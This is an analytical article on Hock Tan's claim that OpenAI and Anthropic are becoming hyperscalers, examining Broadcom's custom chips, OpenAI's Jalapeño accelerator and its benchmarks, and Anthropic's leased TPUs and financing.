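# Hock Tan's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers

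## What Hock Tan said and what a hyperscaler is

CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 Hock Tan told stock analysts he sees OpenAI and Anthropic becoming hyperscalers "in their own right". Tan is the chief executive of Broadcom, an American chip company that supplies both. A hyperscaler is, roughly, a company that runs computing at the scale of Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, and both labs still rely on the big cloud companies to run those products. Tan was answering Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, who had asked how far the labs choose their own chips, given that other companies provide their sites and much of their money.

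### Broadcom, its chips and the gigawatt

Broadcom sells semiconductors and business software. Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. AI chips and the networking gear that links them accounted for $16.7 billion of that, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

Most of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from accelerators, chips built for the large, repetitive calculations that AI models need. The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia sells to any buyer. GPUs still run most AI workloads, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). Broadcom instead develops each chip with one customer, for that customer's workloads, and calls these chips XPUs. They made up 73 percent of its AI revenue in the quarter, or about $12 billion. Google has bought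 its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) this way for about ten years. Tan claims that a chip fitted to one company's models will outperform a GPU on those models at about half the cost.

Broadcom and its customers count orders in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a "gigawatt of compute" is however much AI hardware needs that much electricity to run. The unit doesn't specify the number of chips or their speed. Chips change with every generation, and newer ones each draw more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. A site's power supply changes much more slowly and limits how much hardware the site can hold, so an order in gigawatts also shows how much construction is needed. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 1 gigawatt of Broadcom's chips in 2026 and another 5 in 2027. Both deployments need what the industry calls land, power and shell, meaning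 a plot, an electricity supply and a finished building for the machines.

### The exchange

Arya responded to that last point by observing that the labs often get their land, power and building shells from cloud providers, and sometimes from companies tied to Nvidia. The labs also depend on such partners for funding. A cloud provider that owns a building may have its own view of which chips should go into it. Arya therefore asked how much of the labs' use of a given chip is their own decision, and what makes Tan certain that the orders for 2027 and 2028 will come to Broadcom. He also asked why Google, which keeps saying it is short of computing supply, was not buying more from Broadcom than the two labs were.

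Tan began by saying that four of Broadcom's six XPU customers can pay for their own hardware. Broadcom helps arrange financing for Anthropic and OpenAI, which he compared to "two geniuses" in the middle of Mongolia who need to get to college. He said each gigawatt the labs deploy could earn them $30 billion a year, which he called "a hell of a business model".

Tan said that the labs want first-party compute (capacity they control themselves rather than rent as a service) and silicon optimised for cost and performance, and that they want to run their own data centres as soon as they can. He agreed with Arya that the labs currently use third-party cloud services to deploy their models. In the long term, though, he expects them to be "no different from a hyperscaler", running their own data centres and selling the world access to their models themselves through APIs (application programming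 interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a model). "It's not speculation," he said. "It's actually happening". He added that Broadcom was in the midst of enabling it.

Tan's answer is strange because the question was about 2027 and 2028, and he replied with a long-term forecast. He did not say why Google was not buying more. He also did not point to any contract that lets a lab choose the chips in a building someone else owns, which would have settled Arya's doubt. If the labs end up running their own buildings, no cloud provider can overrule them on chips, and Arya's worry goes away. But the orders in question fall due before that happens.

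Tan also combines a prediction with a claim about the present. He says the labs "are going to be" hyperscalers, but also that the change is already happening. Good evidence that the change has begun can still give little support to the prediction. A lab that opens one data centre of its own has begun the change Tan describes, but may still rent most of its capacity ten years later.

The CRN and Statementdog versions of the call match on the phrases that make the hyperscaler claim, but published accounts differ on other wording. The full transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), from a Chinese-language site for investors, has Tan expressing high confidence that Broadcom "won't ship" $350 billion of AI chips over the next two years. CRN has "we will ship", which must be right, because Tan had just added up forecasts of $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for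 fiscal 2028, and he said in the prepared remarks printed in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* that Broadcom had secured the supply for both. The Statementdog transcript also has the labs offering "assess models" to the world, where CRN has "access models". Benzinga's *Why Broadcom CEO Hock Tan Called Anthropic and OpenAI 'Two Geniuses'* (2026) places the geniuses in Mongolia, and Statementdog places them in outer Mongolia.

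### What Broadcom stands to gain

Tan is an interested party in several ways. He expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and OpenAI its second largest in 2028, so the revenue forecast depends heavily on two companies that cannot yet pay for all their hardware from their own cash flow. Broadcom has also taken on some of their credit risk. In June 2026 it set up a financing programme for the two labs with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and it promised to cover part of any losses the lenders suffer. In the autumn, Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing names the loan as a source of potential conflicts of interest.

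The word "hyperscaler" is useful to a company in Broadcom's position. Investors think of hyperscalers as firms that choose their own suppliers and pay their bills. A startup that rents from a cloud provider seems less able to do either, and Arya had raised both concerns. By saying the labs were becoming hyperscalers, Tan could defend both the order book and the loans. He said openly that investing in the labs "makes economic sense for Broadcom."

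None of this makes him wrong, and he does know things that outsiders do not. When Will Stein of Truist Securities asked about land, power and shell, Tan replied that Broadcom goes through each customer's sites with that customer before it believes in an order, because construction takes so long. The forecast already reflects those checks, by his account, and Broadcom could ship significantly more chips than it has promised. So his statements about how much the labs are building deserve some weight. They are much weaker evidence about who will own and operate what gets built, since a chip supplier mainly needs to know that a building will be ready, and a rented building is as good for that purpose as any other. The press release that Broadcom put out on the same day is also more guarded than Tan was. Among the risks to its results it lists the loss of significant customers and swings in the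 timing and volume of their demand. (Most companies print warnings of this kind, so not too much should hang on it.)

### Two kinds of hyperscaler

Analysts tend to define the word by listing the companies it covers. The research group Epoch AI, in estimating who owns the world's Nvidia chips, counts Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle as the five top hyperscalers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the same companies except Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. Epoch AI also puts xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a separate class of model developers, even though it estimates that xAI owns a large stock of chips. These classes are meant to make the estimate workable, not to define a hyperscaler, but they suggest that owning a lot of AI hardware does not by itself make a company one.

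Broadcom's executives use the word more broadly. Earlier on the same call, Charlie Kawwas, who heads its semiconductor business, referred to the companies that build XPUs with Broadcom as AI hyperscalers. Taken literally, that already includes OpenAI. If "hyperscaler" just means a very large buyer of AI chips, Tan's claim is close to true by definition and gives investors little information. The claim is interesting only if OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers in the same sense as the established four.

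Those four stand out most plainly for how much they spend. Fitzgerald puts their combined capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Their combined guidance for the full year is $720 billion to $740 billion.

| Company | 2026 capital spending, as guided in January | As guided in October | Sells general cloud computing |
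|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Yes |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | Yes |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | No, mainly serves itself |

These sums are only a rough guide to computing capacity, partly because Amazon's total includes warehouses. The total also depends on what one counts. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate by the data firm FactSet that put hyperscaler spending for the year near $800 billion by including finance leases and prepayments. Still, a hyperscaler in 2026 spends well over $100 billion a year.

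The last column of the table matters more for Tan's claim. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell general cloud computing. Any company can rent servers, storage and databases from them, for whatever purpose it likes, and this is the business most people have in mind when they say "hyperscaler". Meta spends on a similar scale but builds mainly for its own services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Its custom chip, which it also develops with Broadcom, is designed to run AI models and to recommend content, and both jobs serve Meta's own products. (The division is not perfectly clean. Google runs its search engine and its own AI models on the same sort of infrastructure that it rents out.)

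Tan's own words make the labs sound more like Meta than like Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google, the companies CRN compared them to when paraphrasing him. Everything on his list concerns computing that a lab would use for its own models. He did not suggest that OpenAI or Anthropic would rent out servers for a bank's payroll system or a retailer's website. The labs would differ from Meta in that outside customers would pay them directly for access to their models. That makes them somewhat like the cloud sellers, though they would sell only one kind of product, made in-house. The most natural reading of Tan's forecast is that each lab will become a very large operator that mainly serves itself and sells what its own models produce.

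On that reading, a lab needs the scale to qualify, but not a general cloud business. Tan put the value of Broadcom's products at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, which would make the 5 gigawatts Anthropic plans to buy for 2027 worth $100 billion to $150 billion. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, used Broadcom's revenue forecast to estimate only $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, a total of $55 billion to $60 billion. Even the lower total is around two fifths of what Meta expects to spend on everything in 2026. The scale is therefore plausible, provided that the buildings are ready and lenders supply the money.

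It may also have become easier to turn into a hyperscaler. In *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, the newsletter writer Kim splits a hyperscaler into an operating half and a financing half and argues that Nvidia now supplies both to outsiders. For the operating half, Nvidia offers software to run large fleets of GPUs and reference designs for whole data centres to any competent team that has a site. On this view, companies can now get know-how from a supplier that the big cloud companies guarded for years. Broadcom seems to play a similar part in the labs' plans, supplying custom chips and arranging credit. Tan's phrase makes it easy to overlook the fair question of whether a company assembled from such parts is a hyperscaler "in its own right".

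### Four tests

Tan's answer contains four claims, and some could be true of a lab while others are false. Each can be checked against contracts and filings. Tan was talking about both the labs' current position and what they have committed to, so it helps to check each claim against both.

A lab meets the own-silicon test if it has a chip designed around its own models and can decide which chips go into the sites it uses. It can have outside help with the design, since Google and Meta also develop their accelerators with Broadcom. OpenAI has Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom for its own workloads. Anthropic is buying TPUs, which Google designed, through Broadcom. Arya asked about the power to decide which chips go into a site. Having a custom chip does not guarantee that power, and even an excellent chip is of little use to a lab that has no site where it can install it.

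*Own data centres.* Requiring a lab to own the land and the building would be too strict, because the established hyperscalers would fail too. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, and by Kim's count Microsoft has signed $329 billion of leases that have yet to begin. A better test is whether the lab operates the site, which means choosing the equipment, running it from day to day and deciding what to do when something breaks. Announcements can mislead on this. Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres, which it would build with a partner, Fluidstack. Analysts quoted in Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* read the plan as a hedge against the cloud companies and a bid for more control over supply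 and costs. That fits the motive Tan describes, but it is unclear how much of the control passes to Anthropic and how much to Fluidstack.

*Own capacity*, which Tan calls "first-party compute", refers to the machines inside the building. A company like Meta usually owns its machines, pays for them and decides what runs on them, and cash from the business has covered the purchases. (This has been less true lately. Kim notes that Google has just had its first quarter of negative free cash flow and has raised $50 billion in new equity.) At the labs, these roles are split among different parties. A separate Epoch AI study of AI financing found that lenders have put up roughly $35 billion for the TPU systems that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom conditionally supports much of that debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Under such an arrangement, Anthropic may well have the machines to itself for years,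 which is much more than a cloud customer has, but only as long as it keeps up the payments. Whether this counts as owning capacity depends on whether "own" means control or property, and Tan did not say which he meant.

Tan expects the labs to be the "first party" that offers their models to the world. Currently, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell models from one or both labs on their cloud platforms. For a long time Amazon offered Claude and Microsoft offered OpenAI's models, but the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Amazon has now gained access to OpenAI's models and Microsoft to Claude. This is some evidence against Tan's forecast, since a lab moving toward selling everything itself would have little reason to add resellers. But a lab can add resellers and still make most of its sales directly. The better tests of the forecast are how much of each lab's revenue comes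 from direct sales, and whose computers run the models when customers buy through a reseller.

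## How OpenAI gets its own chip

OpenAI designed Jalapeño, its first accelerator, for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Broadcom turned the design into something a factory could make. Tan's general claims about custom chips, including that they cost half as much as a GPU, rely heavily on Jalapeño because OpenAI has published test results for it.

### From workload to working racks

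A custom accelerator begins with the customer's software. The lab works out which calculations take its models the most time, how long prompts and replies tend to be, and how fast users expect an answer. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño in June, Richard Ho, who leads its hardware programme, said his team had shaped the chip around the "kernels, memory movement, networking, and serving patterns" that matter most to frontier models. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one of a model's basic operations on the chip.)

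The lab and Broadcom then settle the architecture, which covers the kinds of processing unit on the chip, the amount of memory, and how one chip connects to the next. The microarchitecture, meaning the inner workings of each unit, comes next. Engineers describe the chip's logic in code and test it at length in simulation, because a finished circuit can't be patched. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), whose *OpenAI Jalapeño* draws on a visit to OpenAI's labs for SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI's simulator predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent. OpenAI told them that using its own models to tighten the circuits had shrunk the matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10 percent.

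Broadcom's largest job is the physical design. Its engineers decide where the transistors and wires go on the silicon and make sure every signal arrives on time. Broadcom also supplies parts that few companies can make well, including the circuits that move data between chips at very high speed, the connections to stacks of fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM), and the packaging that holds processor and memory together. In Statementdog's transcript of the September call, Tan gives much the same list as his reason for expecting Google to stay with Broadcom. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes a similar split, in which OpenAI does the core design and Broadcom adds its knowledge of connectivity. The exact division of work is unclear, but the work on the matrix engine suggests that OpenAI's engineers did much more than hand over a list of requirements.

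The design phase ends with tape-out, when the team sends the finished design to the manufacturer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, manufactures Jalapeño on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Some chips always come out with defects, so OpenAI built in spare capacity that lets it use a chip even if some cores or memory channels fail.

If a mistake is found after tape-out, the factory has to start again. Tan has said that a failed design costs about $30 million and delays the chip by six months. At this scale, the delay matters far more than the money. If a gigawatt earns a lab $30 billion a year, as Tan says, then starting 1.3 gigawatts half a year late would put off almost $20 billion of revenue. (The real loss would be smaller if OpenAI could get GPUs to fill some of the space.) Avoiding such delays is probably the best argument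 for hiring Broadcom at all. Tan says that it consistently takes Google's TPUs from definition to production without having to repeat a tape-out. Jalapeño already has a second version, B0, but it was made to improve the chip, not to fix a failed design. The first version ran all the published tests, and Shan and colleagues put B0 about 25 percent ahead of it in performance per watt.

Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, works with OpenAI on the boards and racks for the finished chips. Each rack of 128 Jalapeños sits beside a second rack of ordinary processors that send them work. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches connect the chips within a rack and can link 16 racks into a single system of 2,048 chips. Shan and colleagues estimate that each pair of racks draws roughly 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 8,000 pairs with a total of about a million chips, or fewer after subtracting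 the power used for cooling.

It is unclear who owns the design. OpenAI calls Jalapeño "first-party silicon", Tan describes it as co-developed, and neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions ownership. It seems most likely that OpenAI owns the architecture and Broadcom keeps the rights to the design blocks it offers every customer, such as its high-speed links. In that case, OpenAI could take a later chip to another design firm, but it would have to replace Broadcom's blocks. Google has done something similar by having MediaTek, a Broadcom rival, work on one version of its TPU.

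### From 10 gigawatts on paper to the first shipments

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced an agreement for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, for use in OpenAI's own facilities and its partners' data centres (Neowin, *OpenAI to design its own AI chips in new 10GW Broadcom partnership*). The first chip's design was nearly finished by then. Shan and colleagues date its tape-out to November 2025, and OpenAI says that initial design to tape-out took nine months, so the design must have begun around February.

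How impressive the nine months are depends on when the count starts. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires in mid-2024, and a new team can make many decisions before it formally begins a design. Both figures are quick, since the industry considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a chip of this class, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

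By the unveiling in June 2026, OpenAI had engineering samples running in its lab at the speed and power it planned for production. On the September call, Tan said that Broadcom had "shipped" Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on 2 August, mentioning it alongside high-volume TPU deliveries. The Jalapeño shipments must have been small, because Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems this year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

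Broadcom plans 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, which it has called a contractual commitment under the larger agreement, and over 5 gigawatts in 2028. The 2028 figure includes both Jalapeño and its successor, which was approaching tape-out in September. A third generation is in development. If both years go to plan, OpenAI will have about 6.3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and will need another 3.7 in 2029 to reach the 10 it announced. The plan fits that schedule, but nearly all of the capacity is still to come.

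The near-term schedule looks tight. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, a thirteenth of the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 chips to come out of the factory near the end of the year. Tan's forecasts use Broadcom's fiscal years, and fiscal 2027 closes around the start of November, so some of the 1.3 gigawatts could easily slip into fiscal 2028.

Tan's 2028 figure is even less certain. He said he had "line of sight" to it, which is weaker than a contract. He also told Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, that his six customers' plans for the two years add up to 30 gigawatts, and that he conservatively expects "somewhat less" to enter production by then. Broadcom's revenue forecast suggests a much bigger shortfall, since $345 billion pays for only 12 to 17 gigawatts at Tan's own price per gigawatt. He didn't say how much of the shortfall would be OpenAI's.

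The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in June that Microsoft was expected to buy 40 percent of the chips. Microsoft wouldn't necessarily use them for its own purposes. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the chip is for OpenAI alone for now, although the company hasn't ruled out a wider rollout. Presumably Microsoft would house the chips and run OpenAI's models on them. If so, that would partly answer Arya's doubt about who picks the chips, and Microsoft would own a large share of "OpenAI's chips".

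### What the tests measured

In June, before any results were public, Tan told reporters that Jalapeño was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs, according to Fortune (2026). By September he was saying it beat Grace Blackwell, which pairs Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with its Grace processors. OpenAI had published the evidence for this stronger claim on 25 August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

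OpenAI tested Jalapeño with InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures the whole process of serving a request. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a reply of about 1,000. OpenAI ran three models whose weights anyone can download: its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 on GPT-OSS and with the newer GB300 on the other two. In the table, Jalapeño's figure comes first in each pair.

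| Model | Compared with | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Time for a whole request | Shortest gap between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s | 0.69 ms vs 1.87 ms |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s | 1.43 ms vs 5.90 ms |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s | 1.44 ms vs 5.48 ms |

Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per unit of power when serving as many people as possible, and it answers a single person 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. Improving one of these usually worsens the other.

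OpenAI also reports some much larger ratios, which need more careful interpretation. For instance, at the fastest speed the GB300 can reach on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño handles 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt. But the GB300 gives up nearly all its throughput to reach that speed, and few operators would run a GPU that way. The ratio therefore compares Jalapeño at a speed it handles easily with a GPU in its worst setting.

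Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 also depends almost entirely on measuring performance per kilowatt. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and the GB300 at 1,400. Converting OpenAI's figures to performance per chip puts the GB300 ahead, with a single Jalapeño handling about 83 percent of the GB300's peak load on DeepSeek R1 and 77 percent on Kimi. OpenAI has a good reason to prefer its own measure. Shan and colleagues say the company is short of data centre power rather than money or floor space, so it wants as many tokens as possible from each megawatt. A buyer with plenty of power and little money would care more about the price of each chip.

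OpenAI divided by the chips' rated power alone, which leaves out host processors, switches and cooling. This could have favored Jalapeño, whose racks draw about 1,250 watts for every 700-watt chip, but it doesn't seem to have changed the result. Shan and colleagues count all the power a site draws from the utility and still put Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost every setting.

SemiAnalysis's work is the closest thing to an outside check on Jalapeño, but it was not an independent test, because OpenAI invited the firm and supplied all the numbers. SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in the lab and confirmed that the answers on a set of maths problems were about as accurate as on Nvidia's chips. It did not run the full benchmark suite. It also notes that a single long prompt followed by a short reply is an easy workload to tune for. AI agents put more strain on the rest of the system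 because they work through many steps and keep returning to a long history. SemiAnalysis has a harder benchmark for agents, but as of August it had seen no results for Jalapeño on it.

So Tan's claim that Jalapeño beats Grace Blackwell is well supported, at least per watt and on this kind of request. The Statementdog transcript then quotes him as saying that Jalapeño is "comparable to very robust GPUs" when it runs OpenAI's workloads. He almost certainly said "Vera Rubin GPUs", Nvidia's newest generation, because he had compared a TPU with Vera Rubin a few minutes earlier. He said this was part of OpenAI's announcement the week before, but OpenAI published no comparison with Vera Rubin. Outlook Business' *OpenAI said its Jalapeno chip outperformed Nvidia’s GB300 in power efficiency*, which relays a Bloomberg report, makes the same point.

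Shan and colleagues also compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which they regard as the fairer comparison. Vera Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, and Nvidia was already starting to ship it in August. The Jalapeño numbers came from OpenAI, and the Vera Rubin numbers were published in July by Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. Both sets of numbers come from early hardware with immature software, so the order could change. "Comparable" still seems a fair description for openly available models. For OpenAI's own models, OpenAI has said only that Jalapeño's advantage "widened further" in internal tests, without giving figures.

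### Half the cost of a GPU

When Rasgon pressed him on prices, Tan changed his claim from half the cost of a GPU to "less than half", but he did not say which GPU he meant or what he counted as cost.

The best clue is Tan's exchange with Rasgon, who had compared his own estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt with the roughly $40 billion that Broadcom's competitors had suggested. Tan replied, "You made my point exactly," so he seems to have been thinking of what a customer pays its chip supplier to fill a gigawatt. But Rasgon's estimate is too low, because he divided Broadcom's forecast revenue by every gigawatt its customers have planned, and Tan had just explained that some of those would not arrive in time. Tan's own range of $20 billion to $30 billion is half to three quarters of the competitors' $40 billion.

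The two amounts may not cover the same goods either. Broadcom mostly sells chips and networking, and OpenAI also has to pay for boards, racks, and the AMD processors in neighboring racks. Nvidia sells much of its hardware as complete systems, so the $40 billion probably includes more. Broadcom's price also excludes OpenAI's spending on its own design team, which OpenAI has to spread over however many chips it buys.

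Price per gigawatt also doesn't account for how much work each gigawatt does, and including that shifts the comparison with Blackwell back in Tan's favour. If the hardware costs half to three quarters as much per gigawatt and handles at least one and a half times as many tokens, the hardware cost per token is half or less. This is a rough estimate based on other people's figures, and adding the missing racks and processors would raise it, but "half the cost" could well be true in comparison with Blackwell.

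It does not seem to be true of Vera Rubin. Labs care most about total cost of ownership, which is the hardware's purchase price plus the cost of housing, powering and running it. Shan and colleagues estimate that, on this measure, the two systems produce about the same number of output tokens per dollar, so the saving over Rubin so far is close to nothing. Rubin is the relevant comparison because OpenAI will install most of its Jalapeños in late 2027 and in 2028, when the GPU it could buy instead will be a Rubin or something newer.

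The saving may grow because Nvidia's Vera Rubin figures include the gains from speculative decoding and Jalapeño's don't yet. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Shan and colleagues say this usually cuts the cost of a token to between a third and a fifth. If OpenAI gets anything like that benefit, Jalapeño's cost would be well under half of Vera Rubin's as measured in July, and Tan would be right after all. But this is a forecast about unfinished software, and Nvidia will be improving its own in the meantime.

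Nobody outside OpenAI and Broadcom appears to have measured the cost directly. The estimate by Shan and colleagues comes from a financial model that uses OpenAI's performance numbers. OpenAI is more careful than Tan. It gives no cost figure in its results and says only that the chip "can help" lower the cost of a successful result. *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Ho, likewise says that controlling more of the hardware "could" lower the cost of inference.

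Some of any saving comes from switching to a supplier with lower margins. This part doesn't depend on the quality of the design, and it would shrink if Nvidia cut its prices. Shan and colleagues count it as part of Jalapeño's advantage, although Broadcom's chip business still kept about 67 percent of its revenue as gross profit in the quarter.

### Why the chip is fast, and what could date it

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it produces the reply one token at a time. For each token, it has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can read from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle much of the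 time.

GPUs can hide the wait for data only by serving a large batch of users together, so that there is always something to calculate. This raises total output but slows each person's reply. Jalapeño shortens the wait. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes its 64 groups of processing cores, each next to its own slice of memory. OpenAI's software places the weights and the cache so that most fetches stay within a slice, and a separate network on the chip handles the exchanges that the groups can't avoid. On a GPU, a request for data passes through a more complicated memory system and takes longer.

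OpenAI also gained from not needing Jalapeño to train models, which lets the chip run at lower power and favour 4-bit numbers. These are coarse but usually good enough for inference. Unlike Nvidia's designers, Jalapeño's didn't have to support older software.

Jalapeño is weak evidence for Tan's view that a custom chip beats GPUs because it is fitted to one company's models. Shan and colleagues say the chip is not specialised for OpenAI's models, and the published tests support this. Two of the three models tested came from other companies, and Jalapeño beat the GPUs on both. The gain seems to come from specialising in inference, whoever made the model. OpenAI's unpublished results might show a further gain from tuning to its own models, but OpenAI attributes the wider lead in those results to the models' size.

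This matters for Tan's larger argument because every big lab would need its own chip if a chip had to fit one company's models to work well. If a good inference chip suits everyone's models, a lab could in principle buy one from another company, and the case for designing its own rests more on price, supply and the ability to plan models and hardware together.

Generality also partly protects OpenAI against the main risk of custom silicon, which is that researchers may change how their models work after the chip's design is fixed. A lab fixes the design a year or more before it has the chip in volume, and then has to run the chip for years. Some operators assign prefill and decode to separate groups of chips, each tuned to its task, which is efficient as long as the balance between the two stays the same. OpenAI runs both on the same chips. The balance has already shifted as models moved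 from answering questions to reasoning at length and then to acting as agents, and OpenAI expects it to shift again.

New software can also adapt the chip to some changes in models. Each new model family needs new kernels, and some of Jalapeño's are about 3,000 lines long. Writing them used to be slow work for specialists. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get all three open models running well within two months, though none had been in its original plan. OpenAI had never written kernels for the form of attention that DeepSeek uses, and Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. (Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it.) For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

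All three of those models are still fairly conventional, though. Jalapeño's layout works because its designers can predict which data the groups of cores will need to exchange. A model that moved data less predictably would lose much of the benefit. OpenAI is also betting on 4-bit arithmetic, since the chip's peak speed in 8-bit is only a quarter of its peak in 4-bit. If future models needed 8-bit numbers to stay accurate, no kernel could recover the lost speed. The next two generations give OpenAI a chance to correct such mistakes, but it can't fix the chips it has already made.

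### What OpenAI still buys

Even with Jalapeño, OpenAI still needs other chip suppliers. In the August results, it says it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other partners widely, for both training and inference. It depends on them more for training, because Jalapeño wasn't designed for that, so for now OpenAI has to train every new model on other companies' chips. Tom's Hardware also doubts that the 4-bit format in which Jalapeño is fastest would be precise enough for training.

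The deals OpenAI announced in 2025 suggest the mix of chips it intended to use. Days before the Broadcom agreement, it signed up for 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs, Neowin reports. *Openai broadcom custom ai chips*, an unofficial copy of a report by The Verge, also lists a 10-gigawatt deal with Nvidia. Taken at face value, the three deals total 26 gigawatts, and Broadcom's share is 10, or a little under two fifths. The terms may have changed since the announcements. Shan and colleagues also name Cerebras, which makes very large and very fast inference chips, among the companies with OpenAI contracts.

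Even a Jalapeño system contains many parts from OpenAI's other suppliers. Each of the 16 trays in the host rack holds two AMD processors, so OpenAI buys 32 of them for every 128 chips of its own. Shan and colleagues guess that the memory comes from Samsung. Nvidia also contributed indirectly, since its GPUs run the OpenAI models that helped design the chip.

Using several suppliers is sensible for OpenAI, which has said that it needs more computing "from every available source". A second or third supplier is useful if one of them runs late. OpenAI can also bargain with Nvidia over the price of inference hardware now that it has a working alternative, and that could save it money on chips that Broadcom has no part in. But only 1.3 gigawatts is due in 2027, most of it late in the year, so the majority of OpenAI's computing will probably run on other companies' designs until at least 2028.

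## How Anthropic buys chips that Google designed

Anthropic has no equivalent of Jalapeño and did not commission the XPUs it gets from Broadcom. They are TPUs, which Google and Broadcom develop for Google's own services and its cloud customers. Anthropic's first orders through Broadcom were for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, and it expects to move to the eighth-generation TPU 8i in 2027. TPUs are Anthropic's largest planned source of computing, although Google's Gemini models compete with Claude.

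### Renting from Google, leasing through Broadcom

Anthropic has rented TPUs from Google Cloud for years. Google buys the chips, installs them in its own data centres and runs them, and Anthropic pays for access as any cloud customer would. The sums are unusual, though. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as Google delivers. (Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so some of the money may go on those.)

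Anthropic also gets TPUs through Broadcom, and these can be installed outside Google's buildings. On Broadcom's June 2026 earnings call (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*), an analyst suggested that Broadcom's chips were only a backstop for Anthropic's latest deal. Tan corrected him, saying, "We were the ones providing the chips to Anthropic."

Anthropic leases these chips. The newsletter Augment Pulse described one lease in which a special purpose vehicle (a company set up for a single deal) buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. In another, an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Broadcom's $42 billion loan exists only to cover that rent. The loan became public in the autumn, but the agreement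 took effect on 31 March. Six days later, Anthropic announced its TPU expansion for 2027, so the lease probably covers some of the new chips.

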